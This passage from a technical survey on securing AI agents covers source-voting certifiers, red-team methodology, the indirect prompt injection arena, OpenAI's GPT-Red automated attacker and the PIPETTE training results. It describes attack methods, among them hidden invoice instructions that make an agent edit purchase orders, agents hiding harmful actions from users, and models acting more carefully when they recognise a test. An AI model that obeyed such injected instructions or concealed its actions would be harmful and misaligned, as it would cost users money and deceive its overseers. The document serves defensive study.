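where Dᵢ is the set of organisations that could each remove listing i. In the example, the smallest such group consists of the UN and the United States, so m is 2. At least one listing survives if the attacker controls m − 1 organisations, which here means one. Someone who simply counted four listings would conclude that the evidence could survive three.

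Shared origins also weaken a vote about details such as a company's registered name. If an attacker changes the name at the UN and both countries copy the change, the false name wins by 3 votes to 1. The condition then becomes N > 2b, where b is the largest number of votes that k corrupted organisations can change. Here N is 4 and a single corrupted organisation can change 3 votes, so the condition fails because 4 is not greater than 6.

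Calculating m exactly can be slow for large sets, and a quick approximation may overestimate it, making the evidence look safer than it is. Missing information about origins creates the same danger. Pandey and colleagues therefore recommend treating all sources of unknown origin as if one organisation controlled them. This causes more abstentions but no unsafe approvals.

The certifier gives each organisation one vote, even when the organisation issues several original documents rather than copies. If the certifier counted documents, a corrupted supplier with two false invoices would outvote one honest source.

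### How often independent sources exist

Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions to find out how often real data have enough independent sources. After they merged lists from the same jurisdiction or body, about 75% of the entities had a single issuing organisation and about 15% had three or more. The 15% is an upper limit, because the researchers could not identify every case in which one authority had relied on another's listing.

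They also looked at 450 software packages from npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. An attacker might replace a package with a malicious one, so the agent needs to confirm which code repository the package came from. About 16% of the packages seemed to have three witnesses to their source: the npm registry, a signed record of how the package was built, and a statement in the repository itself. But none of the 450 packages had three independent witnesses, because GitHub both hosted the repositories and produced the build records, so an attacker who took over a repository could forge both the build record and the statement.

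Two witnesses are still useful. When the researchers simulated an attacker who changed the registry's entry, the certifier detected the disagreement for every package that had a second witness, and it approved no malicious source. But it could not determine which witness was right, so a person would have to investigate.

### A trial with five models

In their main trial, Pandey and colleagues gave five language models the documents for 80 payments. Each payment had five sources, and for 54 of the payments an attacker had placed a false value and a prompt injection in one source. They compared the certifier with an unprotected agent that read all the documents together and paid whatever the model proposed.

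| Model | Followed the injection in the tampered document | Fraudulent payments by the unprotected agent | Fraudulent payments with the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages in the table are shares of the 54 attacked cases. GPT-5.5 accepted the false value in every tampered document when it read that document alone, but sometimes rejected it when it could see the other four. The certifier worked even when the model accepted the false value, because four correct readings outvoted the false one. The certifier wrongly abstained in at most one of the 26 cases without an attack. When there were three sources and it required all of them to agree, it abstained in up to 12% of those cases.

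Zero failures in 54 attacked cases per model is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, so the assurance of safety comes mainly from the proof. The attacks were also fixed in advance. In a separate test of 2,000 simulated cases, an attacker program revised its false records after each refusal and never got the certifier to approve a wrong payment, but that test did not include a language model. No one has yet tested the certifier against an attacker who adapts to a live model.

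In another run of 80 payments per model, Pandey and colleagues compared the certifier with simplified versions of other defences. The simplified version of the rule behind CaMeL and FIDES refused every payment because all the evidence came from untrusted sources. The certifier made the correct payment in 96% to 100% of cases. The comparison favours the certifier because every payment had several sources. On AgentDojo, where each fact has one source, the certifier would abstain every time.

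### The assumptions behind the certificate

The proof depends on four assumptions:

- Nobody can forge a document from an organisation they do not control.
- The bank records and the list of approved accounts are correct.
- Every document carries a trusted identifier that links it to the right transaction.
- The language model correctly extracts the values from honest documents.

The last assumption, sound extraction, is the most fragile because the same model usually reads every document. Suppose it misreads 1% of honest documents. If its errors are independent, it has about a four-in-a-million chance of misreading at least three of the four honest documents in an attacked case. But if it makes the same mistake in all four whenever it makes one, the chance is 1%, and adding sources does not lower it.

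Pandey and colleagues looked for such shared mistakes in 654 readings of honest documents with each of six setups and never found the same wrong value for two honest documents from the same case. Some models occasionally changed the Cyrillic letters in one company's name to Latin ones. The program treated the two spellings as different companies, so Claude Haiku 4.5's inconsistent spelling led to abstentions in 4% of cases. These results suggest that shared errors are rare for these documents, but they do not rule out a fault in the model or an attack on the company that runs it.

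The certifier also fixes the type of action, the transaction and the permitted sources from the user's request before it reads any untrusted document, much as CaMeL fixes its plan. Otherwise, an attacker could steer the agent to a different, genuine bill, and every source would confirm the wrong transaction.

### RobustRAG for written answers

RobustRAG, a method that Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, uses a similar vote for models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The model answers from each passage separately, and a program combines the answers. Pandey and colleagues describe RobustRAG's certificate as a limit on how far the quality of the final answer can fall if an attacker inserts up to a given number of passages. The certificate can cover free text, for which Pandey and colleagues' own certifier has no rule.

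However, RobustRAG counts each passage separately, even when several come from the same source. If a certificate covers two false passages out of ten, an attacker may exceed that limit by getting one false article republished on three websites. Grouping passages by origin would help, but web pages seldom include the sources of their claims.

### CAGE for tool results

CAGE, the method by Delattre and colleagues for authorising an agent's actions, deals with small errors in tool results rather than deliberately false information. A program may attach the wrong origin to a result or use a slightly outdated number. In their example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The score is recorded as coming from a credit check, which permits scores up to 0.60, but it may really come from a sanctions check, which has a limit of 0.52. The correct score may also differ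 from the recorded one by up to 0.10.

| Possible error | Highest possible score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Permitted |
| Outdated score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Permitted |
| Wrong label | 0.46 | 0.52 | Permitted |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Forbidden |

A system that checked each kind of error separately would approve the transaction. CAGE tries every plausible label and, for each one, checks the whole range of possible scores. It refuses this transaction and sends it to a person. For written rules like these, the check is exact. If the rules exist only as examples of past decisions, CAGE has to train a model to imitate them, and the certificate then covers only that model.

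The gate reads the structured record and the proposed action but ignores any accompanying text, so a prompt injection in that text cannot change the gate's decision on a given action. The injection can still influence which action the model proposes. The certificate does not cover invented records, compromised tools or errors larger than the declared limits.

Wider limits protect against more errors but cause more refusals. In the example, CAGE approves a credit check only if the score is at most 0.42, because a higher score might exceed the sanctions limit. If the labels are always correct and the scores are up to date, the company's own rules permit every transaction with a score between 0.42 and 0.60, but staff will still have to review them all.

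## Testing with realistic attackers, human and automated

A guarantee about the program around a model holds only while its assumptions are true, such as the assumption that nobody can alter the list of approved bank accounts. Red teamers, the people or programs that play the attacker, can look for ways to make those assumptions false. A buyer can learn more from their results when the test closely resembles real use.

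### What makes a test realistic

Suppose a company wants to test an AI assistant that reads its email and pays its bills. The red team should attack the whole deployed system. If it attacks only the language model, it will overlook the filter that might stop the attack and the payment tool that makes a mistake expensive. The red team should also pursue a goal that a real attacker might have, such as diverting a supplier's payment.

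A realistic test limits the attacker to the access and number of attempts a real attacker would have. For example, a stranger can email the assistant but cannot read its reasoning, and the mail server may block them after twenty messages. Testers also need a harm they can check, such as money leaving a test account. They can confirm this in the account's ledger, rather than rely on the assistant's description of what it did, which may be false.

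*OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes three decisions for organisers: whom to put on the team, how much access to give them, and what guidance to provide. Each decision can affect what the team finds. For example, an accountant may spot a weakness in invoice handling that a programmer would miss, and a team told to look for data leaks may never try the payment tool.

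Organisers sometimes make tests less realistic on purpose. They may switch off filters to learn how the model behaves on its own, or show attackers more than an outsider would see so that they find weaknesses sooner. The attackers' success rate then applies to that test setup and may differ from the rate against the finished product.

### Worst-case attackers and attackers seen in practice

Researchers disagree about how strong the attacker in a test should be. Some assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, as Nasr and colleagues did when they attacked 12 published defences. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

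*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), is the best-known statement of the opposing case. They point to abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics, while research papers are full of powerful algorithms. The material they published with the paper includes 100 "evasive" phishing pages and an analysis of a 2021 anti-phishing challenge.

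*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to programs that detect network intrusions. An outsider cannot access the detector's gradients and normally cannot query it. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks in this field and achieve little. It also cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who observed that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

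That absence of evidence is hard to interpret, because a malicious file doesn't show how its maker designed it. Attackers may also use simple tactics only because these still work, and change them once defences improve. An attacker also doesn't need gradients to search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, much as Square Attack does with images.

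A worst-case test checks whether any attacker within stated limits can defeat a defence, which matters to a developer who wants to rely on it for years. A test with attackers seen in practice estimates how much harm to expect from current attackers, which helps a company decide where to spend this year's security budget.

A hypothetical company faces 10,000 crude attacks a year, of which 1% succeed, and one expert attack a year, which always succeeds. Halving the success rate of the crude attacks prevents 50 successful attacks a year, while halving the expert's success rate prevents one every two years. But if each successful crude attack costs the company $100 and each successful expert attack costs $1 million, the first improvement saves $5,000 a year and the second saves $500,000.

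Worst-case tests do not necessarily cover simple attacks. A phisher may redesign a whole web page, but a test that limits the change in each brightness value to 8/255 would exclude that attack. A detector that withstands every change within that limit could still miss the new page.

### The indirect prompt injection arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which people attacked AI agents. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with $40,000 in prizes, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Excluding duplicates, the data contain 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models.

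The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with various tools, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario had an ordinary user task, one place where the attacker could write, and one harmful action. For example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

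In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed this from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the concealment. Of all attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

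Requiring concealment lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the conditions for concealment in only about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met them in about a quarter of the attempts where it carried out the action, which implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of all attempts. The rates for the harmful action alone are more relevant to a company that would lose money whether or not the agent admitted its mistake.

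Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testers who reuse attacks collected from weak models will therefore learn little about a strong one. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses.

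Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because the attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. That is too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same access might succeed more often. The organisers also turned off the developers' filters and, for most models, the reasoning mode. They could not run every attack several times, and many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model.

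Anthropic proposed the competition, and attacks succeeded least often against its models. Employees of several other developers co-wrote the paper. The organisers hid the models' names from competitors and gave each competitor a different set of invented names, which made it hard to favour a particular company.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has continued with new rounds up to August 2026. The report also describes a three-week contest against production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a finished product. Attacks on those systems are closer to what a customer would face than attacks on a model without its filters.

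### Success against the number of attempts

Testers can measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds by plotting the share of targets the attacker has beaten at least once after n attempts. A success rate per attempt does not measure this. If attempts are independent, the share follows the formula for pass@k, with the attacker's successes counted instead of the agent's.

In the invented example below, system F has a serious flaw in 12% of tasks and is safe in the rest. System G has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the task.

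| Attempts per task | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 12% | 10% |
| 100 | 12% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 12% | nearly 100% |

The curves cross at about 13 attempts. G is the better choice if an attacker gets only a few tries, and F if the attacker can continue for days. A report that gives the success rate at only one number of attempts would not show this reversal.

The arena's results for Claude Opus 4.5 look like a mixture of F and G. Competitors made about 12,000 attempts on it, or 324 per scenario if they spread them evenly. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario, they would have beaten it in about 80% of scenarios, but they beat it in only 35%. Its weaknesses were probably concentrated in certain scenarios, although competitors may also have made few attempts in others.

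Dziemian and colleagues instead plotted the total number of successful attacks against the number of attempts. For every model, the total rose almost in a straight line, so the competitors did not run out of successful attacks within the three weeks. But the total includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so it can keep rising at the same rate even if competitors have stopped finding new weaknesses.

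A real curve can also differ from the formula because attackers learn from their failures. In a search attack on the production malware detector, trying more candidates per step helped at first, but the gains shrank. A flat curve may mean that the remaining targets are safe, or that this attacker has nothing new to try.

Failed attempts in a competition cost nothing, but in real use they can give the attacker away. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that staff notice each failed attempt with probability d and then shut the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

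$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of being detected, and detection stops the attack, the attacker has about a 20% chance of success. An attacker with unlimited unnoticed attempts would eventually succeed. Testing the model alone therefore cannot measure the benefit of monitoring. Monitoring offers much less protection if the attacker can practise on a copy of the system.

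### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described an automated attacker that practises in this way. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a language model to find prompt injections and jailbreaks, starting from GPT-5.5. They used self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models train against each other:

1. The training program picks a task, a defending model, a harmful goal and one place where the attacker may write, such as a web page.
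2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that an outsider could not reach.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack succeeds. The defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task.
5. The program updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

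The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weakness.

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the arena, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. The news report *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* gives success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people.

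Much of this lead comes from practice against the defender. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack but did much better when it could test its drafts. In a separate experiment with another model as the attacker, revising one attack step by step succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

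Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would not generate. How people compare with automated attackers also depends on how testers score the people. Nasr and colleagues found that a crowd did better than their search program when they pooled the crowd's successes, whereas Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates.

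The most realistic trial involved a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. An AI agent built by the company Andon Labs talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

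GPT-Red achieved all three goals on the real system by posing as a trusted administrator. The goals were plausible, and anyone could check the prices and orders afterwards. But the trial covered only one agent, in the attacker's own building, and a criminal might not have had a good simulation to practise on. The trial shows that practice on a copy can carry over to a real system, but not how often it does.

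OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in the arena's scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, which come from the user's side of the conversation.

The 4% figure partly measures resistance to an attacker used in GPT-5.6's training, and an attacker with different methods might succeed more often. In harder tests, which used especially strong attacks or types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Some of the remaining failures may be errors in the tests. Wallace and colleagues say the finished product has further protections that they left out of the tests.

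OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender and ran the tests, so it had a commercial interest in good results at every stage. *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports that the company will not release GPT-Red, so outsiders cannot repeat the central experiments. They can still test GPT-5.6 with their own attackers.

### Variety and volume in training attacks

Developers often train a model on the attacks that a red team has found. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found a case in which more successful attacks did not make a better defence. They collected attacks on two small open models with two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and with their own, PIPETTE-Red. They then trained a separate copy of each model on each collection.

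The final test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and exposed every trained model to three attack methods not used in its training. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack method. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and gets a reward for finishing them safely. In supervised training, it imitates recorded correct actions.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer attacks | PISmith attacks | PIPETTE-Red attacks |
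|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, number of attacks | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, number of attacks | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on 7,132 attacks was more vulnerable to attack than the one trained on 4,282. He et al. suspect that PISmith had applied the same few strategies to more tasks. Training on many variations of one strategy may not protect a model against a different one.

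To test this explanation, the researchers had one language model describe the strategy behind each attack and another rate how well the strategies in a collection accounted for unfamiliar attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection for Qwen levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The collection from PIPETTE-Red, which receives an extra reward for successful attacks that use new strategies, reached about 0.60.

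The test used only 40 tasks. The difference between 47.5% and 27.5% is 19 tasks against 11, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. In the other three comparisons between PISmith and RL-Hammer, the difference is one or two tasks, and in one of these comparisons the larger collection gave the better defence. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simpler attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

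PIPETTE-Red's collection was both the most varied and the largest, so its good results could be due to variety, size or both. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not check the automated ratings of variety against human judgement. A cleaner experiment would train models on equally large collections that differ only in variety. The results still show that a larger number of successful attacks does not guarantee a better defence, and they make variety the most likely explanation.

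OpenAI noted in earlier work that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce attacks that are new but ineffective. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that most earlier studies of prompt injection aimed for success and efficiency without making variety an explicit goal. Rewarding variety can also go wrong. RL-Hammer's attacker, as described by He and colleagues, satisfied such a reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text, without changing its strategy.

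Red teams can report variety with a simple number. If a share qⱼ of the successful attacks uses strategy j, the effective number of strategies is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j q_j^2}.$$

Ten equally common strategies give a value of 10. If one strategy accounts for 910 of 1,000 attacks and nine others for 10 each, the value is only 1.2. The value depends on how finely the testers divide strategies, so it is useful only for comparing collections of attacks sorted the same way.

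Varied attacks matter when testing a defence as well as when training one. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, two search methods with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on 50% and 92.5% of tasks. A tester who used only the weaker method would have greatly underestimated the danger. The complete PIPETTE defence, which adds a further training method, reduced these rates to 5% and 10%. The searches used a small attacking model and had no instructions specific to defeating PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker might well do better.

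### Errors in the test itself

A red-team result can be wrong because the test has leaked into training. The arena's organisers share attack data with developers to help them improve their models, which makes the same attacks less useful for later tests. When OpenAI reran the competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, none succeeded. Wallace and colleagues list these attacks as held out from training. But GPT-Red had independently found the arena's most successful type of attack, so GPT-5.6 could be trained on the strategy without seeing the competitors' texts.

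New scenarios and attackers reduce this problem. He and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on another with different tasks, though the two benchmarks share some tools and have similar attack goals. Dziemian and colleagues chose to repeat their competition with new scenarios for the same reason.

A model may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than usual. Suppose it recognises 60% of test cases, and attacks succeed in 1% of those and 10% of the rest. Testers would measure a success rate of 4.6%, although the rate in real use is 10%. They can look for this effect by removing signs of a test, such as invented company names, and checking whether the rate changes.

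The arena offers only indirect evidence on whether realistic material makes models more vulnerable to attack. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts in its coding scenarios, which drew on transcripts of real work, and in 4.8% of attempts in scenarios with other tools. This is the opposite of what such an effect would produce, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding transcripts may have resembled the models' safety training.

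Faulty graders can record successful attacks that did not happen. In one of GPT-Red's training tasks, the developer's rules banned symbols outside a certain set. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases. Grading errors matter most when real successes are rare. In the rerun of human attacks on GPT-5.6, the only success that the grader recorded was a mistake.

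Weak isolation can turn a test into a real attack. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Testers therefore need to block outside connections and check that the block works before they give an agent a harmful goal.

### What incidents can and cannot show

An incident in a deployed system proves that an attack can succeed despite the product's filters, permissions and human checks. It can also reveal an attacker's goal or method that no tester had considered. It cannot by itself show how likely the next attack is to succeed, because nobody knows how many attempts failed.

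Two companies can report the same number of successful attacks but differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose each reports ten in a year. The first faced 1,000 attacks and detected every success, so its attack success rate is 1%. The second faced 10,000 and detected only one success in 50, so about 500 attacks succeeded, a rate of 5%, or five times the first company's.

Concealed attacks are the most likely to be missing from counts of reported incidents. In the arena, agents often carried out a harmful action and then gave the user a normal-looking reply, so the user had no reason to file a report. A company with no reported incidents may therefore have a secure product, poor detection or no attackers yet.

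Dziemian and colleagues cite attacks that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated on Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. These prove that a skilled person could exploit real products, but not that criminals were doing so. Developers can rebuild demonstrations and incidents as test scenarios, then vary the attack's wording, goal and placement to find out whether a fix stops more than the original attack.

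## Combining proofs and tests into one judgement

A buyer may have proofs, test scores and a red team's report about the same system. If they concern the same quantity, the buyer can combine them by arithmetic. Usually they don't, and the buyer has to check whether the tests support the proof's assumptions.

### A lower and an upper bound

Suppose a hospital tests a tumour classifier on 1,000 images. For 400 of them, a verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer under every permitted change. An attack program fails to cause an error on 650 images, including those 400. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound:

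$$40\%\;\le\;\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}(f)\;\le\;65\%.$$

The remaining 250 images that survived the attack (25% of the total) are undecided. They could all be safe or all be vulnerable, so the midpoint of 52.5% is not an estimate of the share that is safe. With more computing time, the verifier might prove 100 of them safe, and a stronger attack might succeed on 60 others. The range would then shrink to between 50% and 59%.

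The extra work can be worthwhile only if the hospital requires between 40% and 65%, because the undecided images don't affect the decision outside that range. The proofs already show that the classifier meets a requirement of 35%, and the attacks already show that it fails one of 70%. These figures describe the 1,000 test images. For new images from the same source, sampling error widens the range to roughly 37% to 68%.

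Both figures must come from the same classifier, images and threat model. A certified accuracy of 60% for pixel changes up to 2/255 and an accuracy under attack of 45% for changes up to 8/255 can both be correct, but they do not give a range for robust accuracy at any single limit. A proof for changes up to 8/255 and an attack limited to 2/255 do give a range, which holds at every limit from 2/255 to 8/255, because the proof also covers smaller changes and an attack that succeeds within 2/255 also succeeds within any larger limit.

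Each method can also reveal errors in the other. If an attack succeeds on an image that was verified as safe, either the attack made a change that wasn't allowed, the verifier has a bug, or a rounding error caused the conflict.

### Aiming tests at the assumptions of a proof

Most proofs about deployed systems take the form "if these assumptions hold, the system will never do this". Testing the conclusion directly, by running the system and looking for violations, is inefficient, because violations should occur only when an assumption fails. Testers can instead list the assumptions and try to break each one. If the proof is correct,

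$$P(\text{violation})\;\le\;\sum_i P(\text{assumption } i \text{ fails}),$$

whether or not the assumptions fail independently. Suppose tests limit the failure rates of three assumptions to 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%. The total is 20.6%, and further work on the first two would hardly change it. Each limit has its own chance of being wrong, so three limits at 95% confidence guarantee only 85% confidence in the total.

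Some assumptions are too broad to test directly, such as the assumption that nobody has planted a backdoor in the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls it intractable to test every possible trigger. It recommends running a simulated backdoor attack to see whether the system's monitor detects it. If it does, the test supports a weaker assumption, that staff will notice a backdoor of this kind before it does much damage.

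### An agent that pays invoices

In this invented case, a company receives 8,000 invoices a year, worth $400 on average, and expects another 4,000 from a subsidiary it has just bought. An AI agent reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order and proposes a payment. An ordinary program sends the money only if five conditions hold:

- The receiving account is on the company's list of approved supplier accounts.
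- The amount is within 2% of an open purchase order with that supplier.
- The warehouse has recorded the delivery.
- The company has not already paid the order.
- The day's payments total no more than $50,000.

The developers have proved that the program enforces this rule whatever the agent proposes. If the company's records are correct, a payment can therefore be wrong by at most 2% of the order, or $8 on an average invoice. Before testing begins, the managers decide that the company can bear a loss of $50,000 from one incident. The testers then list the proof's assumptions.

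| Assumption | Test aimed at it |
|---|---|
| The warehouse records a delivery only when goods arrive | Invoices from the subsidiary |
| Nobody can change a purchase order through the agent | Red-team attacks |
| Every approved account belongs to the right supplier | False records and calls to staff |
| The program checks one payment at a time | Repeated and simultaneous runs |
| The bank accepts payment orders only from this program | None |
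| Nobody inside the company alters the program | None |

They start with 1,000 of the company's own past invoices. The agent handles 962 correctly, needlessly passes 30 to staff and proposes a wrong payment for 8. The program blocks 5 of those 8 and pays the other 3, which are all within the 2% tolerance. At 95% confidence, the true rate of such wrong payments is at most about 0.8%, or 62 invoices a year. At up to $8 each, they would cost the company at most about $500 a year. The company needs the test to estimate the maximum error rate and the proof to limit the size of each error.

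The subsidiary's invoices are a test under distribution shift. Of the 300 invoices, the agent handles 240 correctly, passes 42 to staff and proposes wrong payments for 18. The program blocks 13 of these payments but makes the other 5, which are for goods that never arrived. The subsidiary's software records a delivery as soon as someone places an order, so the third condition is always met there. The proof is still correct, but one of its assumptions is false at the subsidiary.

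A red team then plays a dishonest supplier in 40 scenarios, using several strategies. It gets the agent to propose a fraudulent payment in 26 of them, but money leaves the test account in only 4. In those 4, the invoice contains a hidden instruction to "correct" the purchase order first. The agent has permission to edit purchase orders, so it raises the order to match the inflated invoice. The company removes that permission, and the red team fails in 40 new scenarios.

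Next, the testers falsify one record at a time. When they put a false account on the approved list, the program sends money to it every time. This is expected, because the proof assumes the list is correct. To find out whether a stranger could get a false account onto the list, red teamers phone the staff who maintain it and pose as suppliers with new bank details. They succeed in 2 of 10 attempts. The company then tells staff to call suppliers back on a known number, and ten further attempts fail. Those ten failures are only weak evidence that the change works, because the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

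For the repeated runs, the agent processes 100 invoices five times each. It is right in 95% of runs, but it handles only 86 invoices correctly all five times. When its decisions vary, it usually pays an invoice in some runs and passes it to staff in others, which wastes time but not money. A worse fault appears when two copies of the agent process the same invoice at once. Both payments pass the fourth condition before the program records either, and the supplier gets paid twice. The developers make the program handle payments one at a time and prove that the new version does so.

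Two assumptions remain untested, because the company has no permission to attack its bank and no test can show what an employee with full access will do next year. If either is false, the daily limit offers no protection. Even if both hold, the limit is too high. Staff review payments every working morning, so someone who gets a false account onto the list after Friday's review could take up to $150,000 before Monday's, three times the loss the company can bear.

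The company therefore restricts the agent. The agent pays from a separate bank account that never holds more than $45,000, and staff refill the account only after the morning review. Staff also approve every invoice from the subsidiary and every payment to an account that changed in the past 30 days. The low balance limits the loss even if someone bypasses the program, provided the bank allows no overdraft. If the bank had been unable to offer such an account, the company should have refused to deploy the agent. The company could let the agent handle the subsidiary's invoices without staff approval once the subsidiary's warehouse records real deliveries.

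The company also has to keep checking the assumptions after deployment, since a software update could change how the warehouse records deliveries. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* found limited integration of proofs and live monitoring in all four fields it surveyed: power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It also describes a vehicle safety practice that would help here. Developers define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it leaves them, and switch to a safe fallback. For the invoice agent, the fallback is to pass everything to staff.

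### Averages and rare, severe failures

The company would have learned much less from a single average of the test scores. Suppose one agent makes an $8 mistake on 3% of invoices and another makes a $45,000 mistake on 0.1%. The second has a better success rate, 99.9% against 97%, but it loses an average of $45 per invoice, while the first loses $0.24.

Qi and colleagues try to make such differences visible. They score agents separately on five properties: reliability, robustness to attacks and faults, safety (staying within permissions), social and ethical alignment, and operational integrity, such as keeping within a budget and recovering from errors. Each scenario s gets a weight w(s) for how common and how serious it is, and the profile of agent a is the weighted average of its scores m over the set of scenarios Q:

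$$\hat{\mathbf T}(a)=\frac{\sum_{s\in Q}w(s)\,\mathbf m(a,s)}{\sum_{s\in Q}w(s)}.$$

Each bold letter stands for a list of five numbers, one per property, so a high score on one property cannot cancel a low score on another. One agent is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on all five properties and better on at least one. Otherwise, the buyer has to decide which properties matter most.

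The researchers tested 13 systems from seven model families on 100 invented scenarios. Almost all the systems scored well on reliability and operational integrity, but the median safety score was 0.23, so the typical system broke a rule in more than three quarters of the safety scenarios. Qwen3-32B and GPT-oss-20B have nearly the same plain average over the five properties, 0.64 and 0.66. Qwen3-32B had perfect scores on three properties but passed only 2 of 22 safety scenarios, while GPT-oss-20B passed 8. That difference would matter to a company whose agent can send confidential files.

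Qi and colleagues also report a risk-weighted failure score, which is the total severity of the failed scenarios divided by the total severity of all scenarios. Severity runs from 1 to 5, so one of the worst failures counts as much as five of the mildest. But in the invoice example, a $45,000 loss is more than 5,000 times as large as an $8 one, so a scale this short still lets many small successes outweigh a disaster.

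Qi and colleagues then used the results to improve the agent Qwen3-8B, which had broken rules in 4 of 24 scenarios (16.7%). They labelled all tool results as untrusted data and added a gate that blocks risky actions, such as sending messages, until someone confirms them. The agent then broke rules in 1 scenario (4.2%) and refused no more legitimate requests than before. The improvement comes from three scenarios, and the researchers had designed both measures after seeing failures in the same 24. One violation in 24 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

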